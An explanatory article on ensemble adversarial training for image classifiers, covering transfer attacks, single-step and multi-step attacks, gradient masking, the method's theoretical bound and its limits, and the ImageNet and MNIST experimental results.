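# Ensemble adversarial training as a defense against transferred adversarial examples

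## Transfer attacks and how ensemble adversarial training works

Ensemble adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist adversarial examples made on other models. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* after finding that a low-compute kind of adversarial training left large classifiers vulnerable to such examples. They train the classifier partly on adversarial examples computed on the classifier itself and partly on examples computed on other, fixed models.

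In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that for every deep network they studied and every image they tried, they found a nearly indistinguishable version that the network got wrong. A relatively large fraction of these adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different initial weights, and even networks trained on a separate set of images. This is called transfer, and it lets an attacker fool a model without access to its internals.

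Researchers usually limit an adversarial perturbation with a budget, ε, which is the most that an attacker may change any pixel value. In most tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ε is 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. These small changes do damage because the attacker can change every pixel at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated the effect for a linear model. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, an attacker who pushes each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

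### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all of the target model's parameters and can use them to compute the gradient of the model's loss. The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error.

Other attackers lack the parameters but can send images to the target and see its output. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divide these attacks by the output they need. Score-based attacks need the model's class probabilities. One of them, LocalSearch, alters a few pixels at a time and keeps whichever version gets the lowest probability for the original label, until the label changes (*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Decision-based attacks need only the final label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the target already misclassifies,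 such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph in small random steps, rejecting any step that makes the target classify it correctly.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a model they have, called the source model, and then uses them on the target model. The attacker doesn't need the target's parameters and doesn't query it.

Ensemble adversarial training addresses this last case. Tramèr and colleagues left attackers who query the target to future work, noting that such an attacker could estimate the gradient if the target returned its confidence scores. They also argued that assuming an attacker without query access is realistic in some settings, since an outsider may have no way to query a classifier inside a larger system such as a self-driving car.

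Papers use the term "black-box attack" differently. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an attack by someone who can only observe the target's outputs, which describes an attacker who queries the target. Tramèr and colleagues use the term mostly for attackers who never interact with the target, and call them "non-interactive" when they need to be precise.

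Their attacker knows a good deal all the same:

- the target's architecture and its training procedure, including the fact that the defender used ensemble adversarial training
- the architectures of the fixed models that supplied training examples
- the distribution that the training images came from

The attacker does not know the target's parameters or the random choices made during training. The experiments gave the attacker slightly more than this definition allows, because the source models were trained on the same images as the target. However, the source model's architecture always differed from the target's, and the paper reports that this made attacks on adversarially trained models stronger.

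### Adversarial training and its attacks

Adversarial training means putting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, into the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a min-max problem, and Tramèr and colleagues adopted the formulation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

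Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and δ the change to the image. L is the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the change within ε that hurts most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: choose parameters so that even this worst loss is small on average. If the trainer could drive the whole expression close to zero, almost no change within the budget would fool the model. (In practice Tramèr and colleagues train on unmodified images as well, as earlier work did.)

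Finding the true inner maximum of a deep network is generally out of reach, so training relies on some attack as a stand-in. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. It treats the loss as a straight slope around x. On a straight slope the best move is to push every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which depends only on the sign of the gradient:

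$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

A variant called Step-LL, for "single-step least-likely class", picks the class that the model considers least likely, y<sub>LL</sub>, and moves the image towards it. The sign therefore flips:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{LL}})\big)$$

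Both are single-step attacks because they compute the gradient once. A multi-step attack takes several small steps, recomputing the gradient at each new point and moving any pixel that exceeds the budget back to its edge. I-FGSM is the multi-step version of FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, and Mądry and colleagues ran it from random starting points within the budget. Multi-step attacks account for curvature in the loss that a single step ignores, so they usually get much closer to the inner maximum when the attacker has the target's parameters.

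### Why ImageNet models trained on single-step attacks

The obvious response is to train on multi-step attacks, which Mądry and colleagues did with good results on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Doing the same on ImageNet was harder in 2017, mainly because of the computation required. Each attack step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so a 20-step attack needs 20 such passes before each model update. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) presents the first ImageNet-scale training with projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack, using 53 machines.

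Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had earlier tried training on multi-step examples on ImageNet. The procedure took a lot of computation, added no robustness and significantly reduced accuracy on unmodified images. They had success with single-step adversarial training, in which the model trains partly on single-step attacks computed against itself. They trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier, and replaced 16 of the 32 images in each minibatch with adversarial versions computed on the model's current state. They drew a new ε for each image, up to 16, because a model trained at one fixed ε resisted only attacks at that ε.

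They chose Step-LL over FGSM because of an effect they named label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to build the perturbation, so a model can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. When they trained and tested with FGSM, the model scored 87.0% on adversarial images at ε = 16 but only 76.6% on unmodified ones, which showed that the test was flawed. The effect disappeared with Step-LL, which doesn't use the true label.

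The training raised accuracy against Step-LL at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell by less than one percentage point. It did very little against multi-step attacks. The trained model had 1.5% accuracy against the iterative version of Step-LL, computed with full access to the model.

Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless expected some protection against transfer attacks, based on how often adversarial images that fooled one model also fooled another. Depending on the pair of models, the share at ε = 16 was 47–59% for FGSM, 30–46% for I-FGSM, and only 9–15% for the iterative version of Step-LL. They suggested, as one possible explanation, that multi-step attacks overfit to the parameters of the source model. The attacks that broke their model therefore transferred worse than the ones it resisted, and they called this protection "indirect robustness".

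The inference has a gap. The transfer measurements used only normally trained models, all from the Inception family, and the tests of resistance to single-step attacks used examples computed on the defended model itself. Nobody had tested the defended model on single-step examples from another model. When Tramèr and colleagues did, they found that the protection was weaker than expected, because a model can learn to weaken the attacks computed on it. There had been a small hint of this in 2014, when an MNIST model that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9% of examples computed on itself and 19.6% of examples computed on an undefended model.

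### The algorithm

Ensemble adversarial training changes where the training examples come from. One model in the paper is an Inception v3 trained with adversarial examples from two static pre-trained models, which are not updated during training.

1. Choose the static models before training starts. Here they are another Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2, a classifier with a different architecture.
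2. Take a minibatch of 16 training images, and pick one of three sources at random: the model in training, the static Inception v3 or the static ResNet.
3. Compute Step-LL examples on that source for half of the images, and put them in place of the originals. The labels stay correct.
4. Update the model in training on the mixed minibatch. Leave the static models alone.
5. Repeat with the next minibatch and a new random choice of source.

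On average, a third of the adversarial examples still come from the model in training, as in single-step adversarial training. The rest come from static models, so changes to the parameters of the model in training cannot make those examples weaker. Because adversarial examples transfer, an example that fools the static ResNet has a fair chance of also raising the loss of the model in training, so it roughly approximates the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues similarly described training against multiple adversaries as a more exhaustive approximation of that maximum.

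"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" claims that the method takes less computation per batch than ordinary single-step adversarial training, because a static model's gradient for a given training image never changes. One could compute these gradients once for the whole training set and store them. With n−1 static models and the model in training as sources, only about one batch in n would then need a fresh gradient computation for the attack. In the Inception example n is 3, so two batches out of three would get their adversarial examples with almost no extra computation. This excludes the initial work of computing the gradients and the space needed to store them.

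In their experiments, however, Tramèr and colleagues computed every gradient during training rather than in advance, which meant holding all the models in memory. To make room, they cut the minibatch on each of their 50 machines to 16 images, where Kurakin and colleagues had used 32. Training also took longer to converge, needing 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the model of Kurakin and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the harder examples and the smaller batches. The saving per batch is calculated correctly, but it depends on computing gradients in advance and does not account for the extra passes.

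### Static models, holdout models and the finished classifier

To test whether the protection extends beyond the static models, the authors kept other models, called holdout models, out of training and used them only as sources of test attacks. The ImageNet experiments used the following sets.

| Model in training | Static pre-trained models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 ("ens3") | Inception v3; ResNet v2 (50 layers) | Inception v4; ResNet v1 (50 layers); ResNet v2 (101 layers) |
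| Inception v3 ("ens4") | Inception v3; ResNet v2 (50 layers); Inception ResNet v2 | the same three |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3; Inception ResNet v2 | the same three |

The 3 in "ens3" is the total number of sources, including the model being trained. In the paper's MNIST experiments, however, the same label means three static models.

No model appears as both static and holdout, but all the models in both sets are Inceptions or ResNets. A test on these holdouts therefore measures resistance to unfamiliar models from familiar families, which is easier than resisting attacks from a very different kind of model. The separation is even smaller on MNIST, where the attack sources are the same architectures retrained from new random starting points.

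Ensemble adversarial training produces a single classifier. The word "ensemble" refers to the group of models that supply training examples, and the static models are not used after training ends. At test time, an image goes through one network, which takes the same amount of computation as it would without the defense.

Later papers sometimes blur these points. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) credits the method with bringing ensemble learning into adversarial training, and discusses it alongside techniques that push several models to differ from one another. It also calls the static models "target models", although they serve only as sources of adversarial examples. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, write that the extra training examples come from "other hold-out models", a term Tramèr and colleagues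 reserve for models kept out of training. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a different algorithm, which uses FGSM examples from all the static models for every image, whereas the original uses Step-LL and one random source per batch. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) distinguishes the models more carefully, listing the network in training, the static pre-trained models and the holdout model in separate columns. Confusing static models with holdout models matters most when reading results, because the classifier has already trained on attacks from the static models, while an attack from a holdout model tests whether the defense generalizes.

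## The theoretical argument and its limits

Single-step adversarial training replaces the worst perturbation within the budget with the result of one gradient step. With FGSM as the attack, the trainer solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\, x^{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here x<sup>FGSM</sup>(θ) is the FGSM example computed on the model being trained, so the parameters θ determine both the loss at the perturbed image and, through the model's gradient, which perturbed image the attack produces. The original min-max problem lacks this second effect because its inner maximum covers every point within the budget, regardless of the gradient.

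Training can therefore reach a low loss in two ways, and Tramèr and colleagues describe both as global minima of the training problem. In the one the trainer wants, no harmful perturbation exists within the budget:

$$L\big(\theta, x^{\text{FGSM}}, y\big) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

In the other, which they call degenerate, harmful perturbations exist but the single step misses them:

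$$L\big(\theta, x^{\text{FGSM}}, y\big) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The trainer measures only the left-hand side. If it is close to zero, the training loss does not show which kind of model resulted.

The degenerate minimum requires a flexible model. In a two-class linear classifier, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so one full step finds the worst perturbation. A deep network can learn a loss that curves around each training image, which makes the gradient at the image a poor guide to the loss further away. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Masking can also occur when the loss is almost flat around an image, but Tramèr and colleagues found sharp curvature in their models. The gradients were larger than usual and pointed in directions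 that were little help to an attacker.

The degenerate minimum is worse than memorising one attack. If a model had only memorised what FGSM images look like, the FGSM images computed on it would still fool other models. At the degenerate minimum, the attack itself is weak, and Tramèr and colleagues found that even undefended models classify the resulting images more easily. They compare this to reward hacking, where an agent maximises its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

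### A one-dimensional illustration

Take an image with a single pixel, a budget of ε = 1, and a model whose loss runs in straight lines between these invented values:

| Change to the pixel | −1 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3 |

At the image, the loss has a slope of −1, so it rises to the left. FGSM therefore moves left by the full budget, to the point −1. The loss there would be 1.1 if the slope stayed constant, but it is only 0.2. The highest loss within the budget is 3, to the right of the image.

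A robust model could have the same training loss. If the loss at +1 were 0.1 instead of 3, FGSM would still go to −1 and the training loss would still be 0.2. A small change to the loss is also enough to hide the weakness. If the loss sloped upwards to the right at the image, FGSM would go to +1, and the trainer would have a loss of 3 to reduce. Reversing the slope between −0.05 and +0.05, 5% of the allowed range, prevents this.

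Now suppose that an attacker computes a perturbation on another model, and that it points to +1. The loss is 3, because the slope of the target model at the image plays no part in the attack. An attacker with the target's parameters can also do better than FGSM by first moving the pixel 0.5 in a random direction and then spending the remaining 0.5 on a gradient step. From +0.5 the slope leads to +1 and a loss of 3, and from −0.5 it leads to −1 and a loss of 0.2, so this attack finds the weakness half the time. (Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea, called R+FGSM.)

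The illustration is misleading about multi-step attacks. In it, a multi-step attack starting at the image would also go left and end at −1, but such attacks easily break real networks trained on single-step examples. A real image has many thousands of dimensions, so an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step has many ways around a bump.

The case for fixed models follows from the example at +1. If a fixed model supplies that example during training, the example stays at +1 however the model being trained changes its own slope. Training can then reduce the loss on the example only by reducing the loss at +1, which is the goal. Tramèr and colleagues call this decoupling the attack from the model. They also considered training a second network to generate the adversarial examples, as Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer had suggested, but expected it to need careful tuning because either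 network could overpower the other and produce a similar degenerate minimum.

Decoupling is only partial in practice, since the model being trained still supplies some of the examples and can still weaken those. The static examples are also limited because they don't adapt. For a given training image, a static model always produces the same Step-LL direction, so two static models cover two directions. A harmful perturbation in another direction may never show up in the training loss.

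### Does training reach the degenerate minimum?

The argument so far shows that a degenerate minimum exists, but not that training reaches it. Tramèr and colleagues looked for evidence in finished models that it does. Later researchers have observed a very similar failure during training, called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly collapses while the model continues to resist the single-step attack used in training.

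Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. By then the training attack had almost no effect, so the model was essentially training on unmodified images.

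Pan also measured the training loss along a straight line from a still-robust running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy against PGD fell by 69–77%. This is good evidence that a robust model and a broken one can have nearly the same training loss. The result fits less well with the comparison to reward hacking, because the collapsed model didn't achieve a better training loss. Pan's explanation is that the weights drift away from the robust region and the training loss does almost nothing to bring them back. That can't fully explain the collapse in plain FGSM training, where Pan reports that the drift has a persistent bias.

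The cause remains disputed. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several other proposed explanations, including self-fitting, gradient misalignment and feature overriding, and compares the failure to a backdoor, where a model overfits to a trigger. According to *SORA* (2026), starting FGSM from a random point during training can prevent the collapse. This fits the illustration above, because with a random start, a bump at the image no longer controls where the attack goes.

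None of these results come from the much larger ImageNet models, so the two failures may not be identical. The central feature of both, though, is that the model has made the training attack harmless.

### From known attacks to future ones

Decoupling gives a reason to expect robustness to attacks from the static models. But the defense is supposed to work against attacks from models not used in training, which requires a further argument.

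Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that a low worst-case loss would guarantee a low loss against any attacker within the budget. But examples from static models only approximate the worst case, so Tramèr and colleagues turn to domain adaptation, the theory of models trained on data from some distributions and applied to data from another.

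They treat each attack as a distribution: draw an image, compute an adversarial example for it on a particular model, and keep the correct label. Training uses the attacks 𝒜<sub>1</sub>, …, 𝒜<sub>k</sub>, and the future attack is 𝒜*. Their Theorem 1 states informally that a model which is robust to the training attacks has bounded error on a future attack, if that attack is not "much stronger" on average. The formal version, Theorem 5, implies that with probability at least 1 − p, every model h in the class ℋ satisfies

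$$R(h, \mathcal{A}^*) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h, \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}) + \operatorname{disc}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{A}^*) + 2R_N(\mathcal{H}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the risk, or average loss, under the future attack. If the loss counts mistakes, this is the error rate. The first term on the right is the average loss on the N training examples. The last two terms account for having a finite sample and shrink as N grows. The Rademacher complexity, R<sub>N</sub>(ℋ), measures how well models in the class can fit random noise.

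The remaining term, the discrepancy, compares how often two models from the class agree on images from one training attack with how often they agree on images from the future attack. Its value is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of models. With several training attacks, the bound uses the average of their discrepancies.

Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of its training attacks, ignoring the sampling terms. If no pair of models changes its agreement rate by more than 5 percentage points between the training attack and the future one, the error rate under the future attack is at most 15%, which is informative. If some pair agrees on 95% of images under the training attack but 35% under the future one, the discrepancy is at least 60 points. The bound on the error rate is then at least 70%, which is nearly useless.

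### How much the bound guarantees

The argument depends almost entirely on the discrepancy, which Tramèr and colleagues do not estimate for ImageNet. Computing it exactly isn't feasible because it requires a search over all pairs of models. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the closely related measure used in standard bounds.

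There is reason to think the discrepancy would be large. Suppose some network in the class could recognise images from the future attack. Then the class, if flexible enough, would also contain a pair of models that agree on every image from the training attacks and disagree on every image from the future attack. The discrepancy would be 100 points, whatever the defended model does. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, make this objection to bounds of this family in general and report that they are usually vacuous in practice. The flexibility of deep networks therefore both gives rise to the degenerate minimum and weakens the bound.

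The informal condition, that the future attack is "not much stronger", is also looser than the formal one, which uses the discrepancy to measure how different the attack is from those used in training. An equally strong attack that fools a different set of models can have a large discrepancy, and so can a much weaker attack, even though it poses little danger.

Theorem 5 also omits terms that appear in related results. Tramèr and colleagues derive it from a theorem in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and Ye, 2013) that uses a distance based on each model's loss against the correct labels. Replacing that distance with the discrepancy, which compares models only with one another, adds a term for any difference in labeling between the two distributions. This term is zero if the perturbations never change the correct label, a reasonable assumption when ε is small. The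 replacement also assumes that some model in the class labels the attacked images correctly.

That assumption is harder to accept, because finding such a model is the purpose of the defense. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009), which introduced the discrepancy distance, avoids the assumption by adding two terms to the bound. These are the lowest error that any model in the class achieves on the new distribution, and the disagreement between the best models for the old and new distributions. The textbook bound in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise includes a "shared-solution error". If no network of the given architecture can resist both sets of attacks, a small discrepancy alone doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

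The formal version also assumes that the model trains only on adversarial examples from static models. Tramèr and colleagues write that the result extends easily to training that also includes unmodified images and adversarial examples generated from the model itself. This seems right for unmodified images, since they come from a fixed distribution. Examples generated from the model itself are a harder case, because their distribution changes with every update and depends on the same model the bound applies to.

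Later work has tried to get more out of this kind of theory:

- *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) treats unmodified and adversarial images as two domains and trains the model to shrink the discrepancy between them. Ensemble adversarial training has no step that does this directly.
- Dai and colleagues replace the comparison between attacks with a property of the trained model: how far its internal features can move within the set of perturbations available to the attacker. The defender can measure this for the perturbations used in training, but needs a further assumption to extend it to a larger set.
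- Rosenfeld and Garg bound the error of one particular model instead of the whole class, which gives much tighter results. They rely on the test data not being chosen adversarially.

An attacker deliberately violates that last assumption. Marchant and colleagues chose test data to make such bounds fail. Their improved method estimated the discrepancy better than earlier methods, but they still warned that the assumptions behind the bounds may not hold.

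The bound of Tramèr and colleagues covers any future attack, but an attacker can choose one with a large discrepancy from the attacks used in training. Later researchers built transfer attacks far stronger than those training attacks. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that stronger formal guarantees seemed out of reach for tasks on the scale of ImageNet, and they relied on experiments to assess the defense.

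## The authors' own experiments on ImageNet and MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues first looked for signs that real models reach the degenerate minimum. They took the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on Step-LL examples, trained an Inception ResNet v2 the same way, and compared both with undefended versions. The ImageNet results below allow perturbations of up to ε = 16, and the error rates under attack come from 10,000 random test images.

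### Evidence of gradient masking

The authors measured how close Step-LL comes to the highest loss possible within the perturbation budget, which they estimated with a multi-step attack. Over 1,000 images, Step-LL reached on average 19% of the estimated maximum on the undefended Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. For Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%.

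The paper confusingly describes Step-LL as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, which suggests a loss 19% below the maximum. A fall to 7% would then mean a better attack. But the authors conclude that the attack is weaker, so the percentages must be shares of the maximum loss.

The direction of the single-step attack also got worse. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations was already low on the undefended Inception v3, at 0.13, and fell to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the authors rule out a flat loss as the explanation.

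The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images under a white-box Step-LL attack, but 36.3% when the Step-LL examples came from an undefended Inception v4. Since the model misclassifies 22.0% of unmodified images, the white-box attack, which uses the model's parameters, added about 5 percentage points of error, while the transfer attack added about 14. On the undefended Inception v3, the white-box attack was stronger, as is usual, causing 69.6% error compared with 43.8% for the transfer attack.

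Examples computed on the adversarially trained model were also weak against other models. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of examples computed on the undefended Inception v3.

### Adding a random step

R+Step-LL is the Step-LL version of R+FGSM, the attack that takes a random step before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' - (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y_{\text{LL}})\big)$$

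The first step moves every pixel up or down by α at random. The second is an ordinary Step-LL step from the new point, using the remaining perturbation budget, ε − α. (R+FGSM is the same attack with the true label and a plus sign in the second step.) Tramèr and colleagues set α to half of ε. The attack still needs only one gradient computation.

They compared it with Step-LL and with a two-step version of Step-LL that computes the gradient twice. These are the white-box error rates, in percent:

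| Attack | Inception v3, undefended | Inception v3, single-step training | Inception ResNet v2, undefended | Inception ResNet v2, single-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 69.6 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 21.4 |
| R+Step-LL | 80.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 37.5 |
| Two-step | 86.3 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 41.6 |

The random step raised the error rate of every model, but by far the most for the trained Inception v3, where the rate more than doubled. Against that model, the attack with the random step was also stronger than the two-step attack, with an error rate of 64.8% compared with 58.3%. The authors conclude that this model's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This holds for only one of their two trained models, since the two-step attack was stronger on the trained Inception ResNet v2.

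R+Step-LL is mainly useful for exposing masking, because its examples transfer worse than Step-LL examples. When transferred from Inception v4 to the trained Inception v3, R+Step-LL examples caused 31.4% error, compared with 36.3% for Step-LL.

### A test for masking

A white-box attacker can do anything a transfer attacker can, since they can ignore the model's parameters. If a transfer attack does better, the white-box attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist, and its low success rate is weak evidence that the model is robust. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advised researchers to test every defense with both kinds of attack.

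Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this as a warning sign of masking, along with a single-step attack beating a multi-step one. They also recommend checking that an attack with an unlimited budget always succeeds, that a larger budget helps the attacker, and that random search doesn't find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. They warn that these checks may miss some cases of masking.

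Athalye and colleagues distinguish masking that a model learns in training, for which they cite Tramèr and colleagues, from masking that the designer builds in, for example by using an operation with no useful derivative. They examined nine defenses published at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on built-in masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Athalye and colleagues left out ensemble adversarial training because its authors claimed only robustness to black-box attacks, so its absence from the list of broken defenses is not evidence that it resists white-box attacks.

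### How well the defense worked on ImageNet

To test the defense, Tramèr and colleagues computed five attacks (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD) on each of the three holdout models and on all three combined, which makes 20 transfer attacks. The last column below gives the error rate under the most successful of the 20. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Unmodified images | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
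|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| | Single-step | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| | Ensemble, two static models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| | Ensemble, three static models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| | Single-step | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| | Ensemble, two static models | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The error rates understate the improvement because they include images that the models get wrong without an attack. The worst transfer attack raised the error rate by about 19 percentage points for the Inception v3 with single-step training and by about 10 for the one with two static models. For Inception ResNet v2, the increase fell from about 15 points to 7. Compared with single-step training, ensemble adversarial training thus roughly halved the error that the worst attack added.

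Ensemble adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy on unmodified images, by 1.6 to 2.2 points for Inception v3 and 0.6 for Inception ResNet v2, relative to the undefended models. Training also took longer. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 needed 175 passes through the data, while a baseline model converged after about 160, and the gap was much wider for Inception v3.

The protection disappears if the attacker obtains the model's parameters. The authors report that white-box R+Step-LL and multi-step attacks were about as successful against ensemble-trained models as against the Inception v3 trained on single-step adversarial examples, which had 64.8% error under R+Step-LL.

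An attacker who knows about the defense might train a model the same way and use it as the source. The authors tried a version of this and found that examples from the Inception v3 trained with three static models did not fool the one trained with two. They also report similar results with smaller perturbations, and with Inception ResNet v2 as the source. This last test was weaker for the Inception v3 trained with three static models, because it had trained on examples from an Inception ResNet v2.

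### Decoupling or diversity?

Static models decouple the attack from the model being trained and add variety to the examples. The authors attribute most of the benefit to decoupling, mainly because adding a third static model barely lowered the worst transfer error, from 34.0% to 33.4%, and raised the white-box Step-LL error from 30.0% to 43.3%. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on each figure is close to one percentage point either way, so the gain on transfer attacks may be zero.

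They explain the rise in white-box error by the smaller share of adversarial examples that came from the model itself, a quarter instead of a third. Another explanation is that the attack improved. Step-LL reached 13% of the estimated maximum loss on the model trained with two static models and 18% on the one trained with three, which is almost the same as on an undefended Inception v3. If the extra static model reduced masking, white-box Step-LL would find more of the adversarial examples that already existed. The model's robustness might then have changed little, and the higher error rate would measure it more accurately.

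Two other results suggest less masking after ensemble training. For Inception ResNet v2, the share of the maximum loss rose from 8% to 14%. The two-step attack again beat R+Step-LL, as expected when gradients are informative.

For each of 500 correctly classified images, the authors then searched for up to 100 perturbations that fool the model and are all at right angles to one another. For the undefended Inception v3, they found more than 50 for 30% of the images. For the model with single-step training and budgets of 10 or more, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. After ensemble training with two static models, only a small fraction of images had many such perturbations.

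The search uses the model's own gradient, so it may find nothing because of gradient masking rather than robustness. The authors attribute the 80% figure to masking. Their more favorable interpretation of the ensemble-trained model depends on that model's gradients being reliable.

### Limits of the ImageNet comparison

The authors chose the attacks themselves, and the strongest was FGSM, a close relative of the Step-LL attack used in training, so the hardest test was fairly similar to the training data. The multi-step attacks they used transferred poorly, unlike later ones, and combining the three holdout models didn't make the attacks stronger.

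The models also differed in their training schedules. The Inception v3 with single-step training received 150,000 weight updates, while the ensemble-trained versions received 450,000 with minibatches half the size. Tramèr and colleagues did not train a single-step model on the longer schedule, so some of the drop from 40.8% to 34.0% could come from the schedule. It probably does not explain the whole effect, because Inception ResNet v2 improved by a similar amount with only slightly more passes through the data.

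### Mixed results on MNIST

On MNIST the authors tested four small networks, A to D. The first three are convolutional, while D has only fully connected layers. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget was 0.3, a far larger share of the range than on ImageNet. The table gives the error rate, in percent, under the worst of 12 transfer attacks.

| Network | Single-step training | One static model | Three static models |
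|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| B | 8.9 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| C | 29.3 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| D | 32.5 | 38.6 | 29.8 |

Ensemble adversarial training succeeded most clearly on network C. With single-step training, the network had only 3.7% error under white-box FGSM but 29.3% under the worst transfer attack, an extreme case of masking. Adding one static model of the same architecture cut the transfer error to 17.2%. This was most of the improvement seen with three static models, which fits the authors' view that decoupling matters most.

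Network D fits this pattern less well. Training with one static model made it worse and also raised its average error over the 12 attacks, from 23.5% to 28.0%. With three static models of different architectures, the average fell to 15.6%, so diversity seems to have mattered more for this network. The authors had found that D was close to linear and so less prone to masking, which would give decoupling less to fix. But they report only one model per setting, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of this.

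Network B gained little, and a good explanation is that it randomly drops some input pixels during training. With single-step training it showed no sign of masking, since white-box FGSM caused 11.6% error and the best transferred FGSM attack 8.9%. When the authors removed the pixel dropping and changed nothing else, white-box FGSM error fell to 4.3%, while R+FGSM error reached 40.6%. This is the paper's cleanest experiment on what masking does. Pixel dropping isn't a general remedy, though, because it brought only marginal benefits in the other networks, and earlier work had found that it significantly reduces accuracy on ImageNet.

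Results on MNIST are weak evidence about harder tasks. Over 80% of the pixels in an average image are pure black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding can undo a change of up to 0.3 for nearly all pixels. Tramèr and colleagues put a rounding step in front of a network trained without adversarial training, and a white-box I-FGSM attack caused at most 11.4% error.

### Single-step training since then

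Training on examples that include a random step might prevent the masking that such a step exposes. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST with network A. After 100 passes through the data, the network classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

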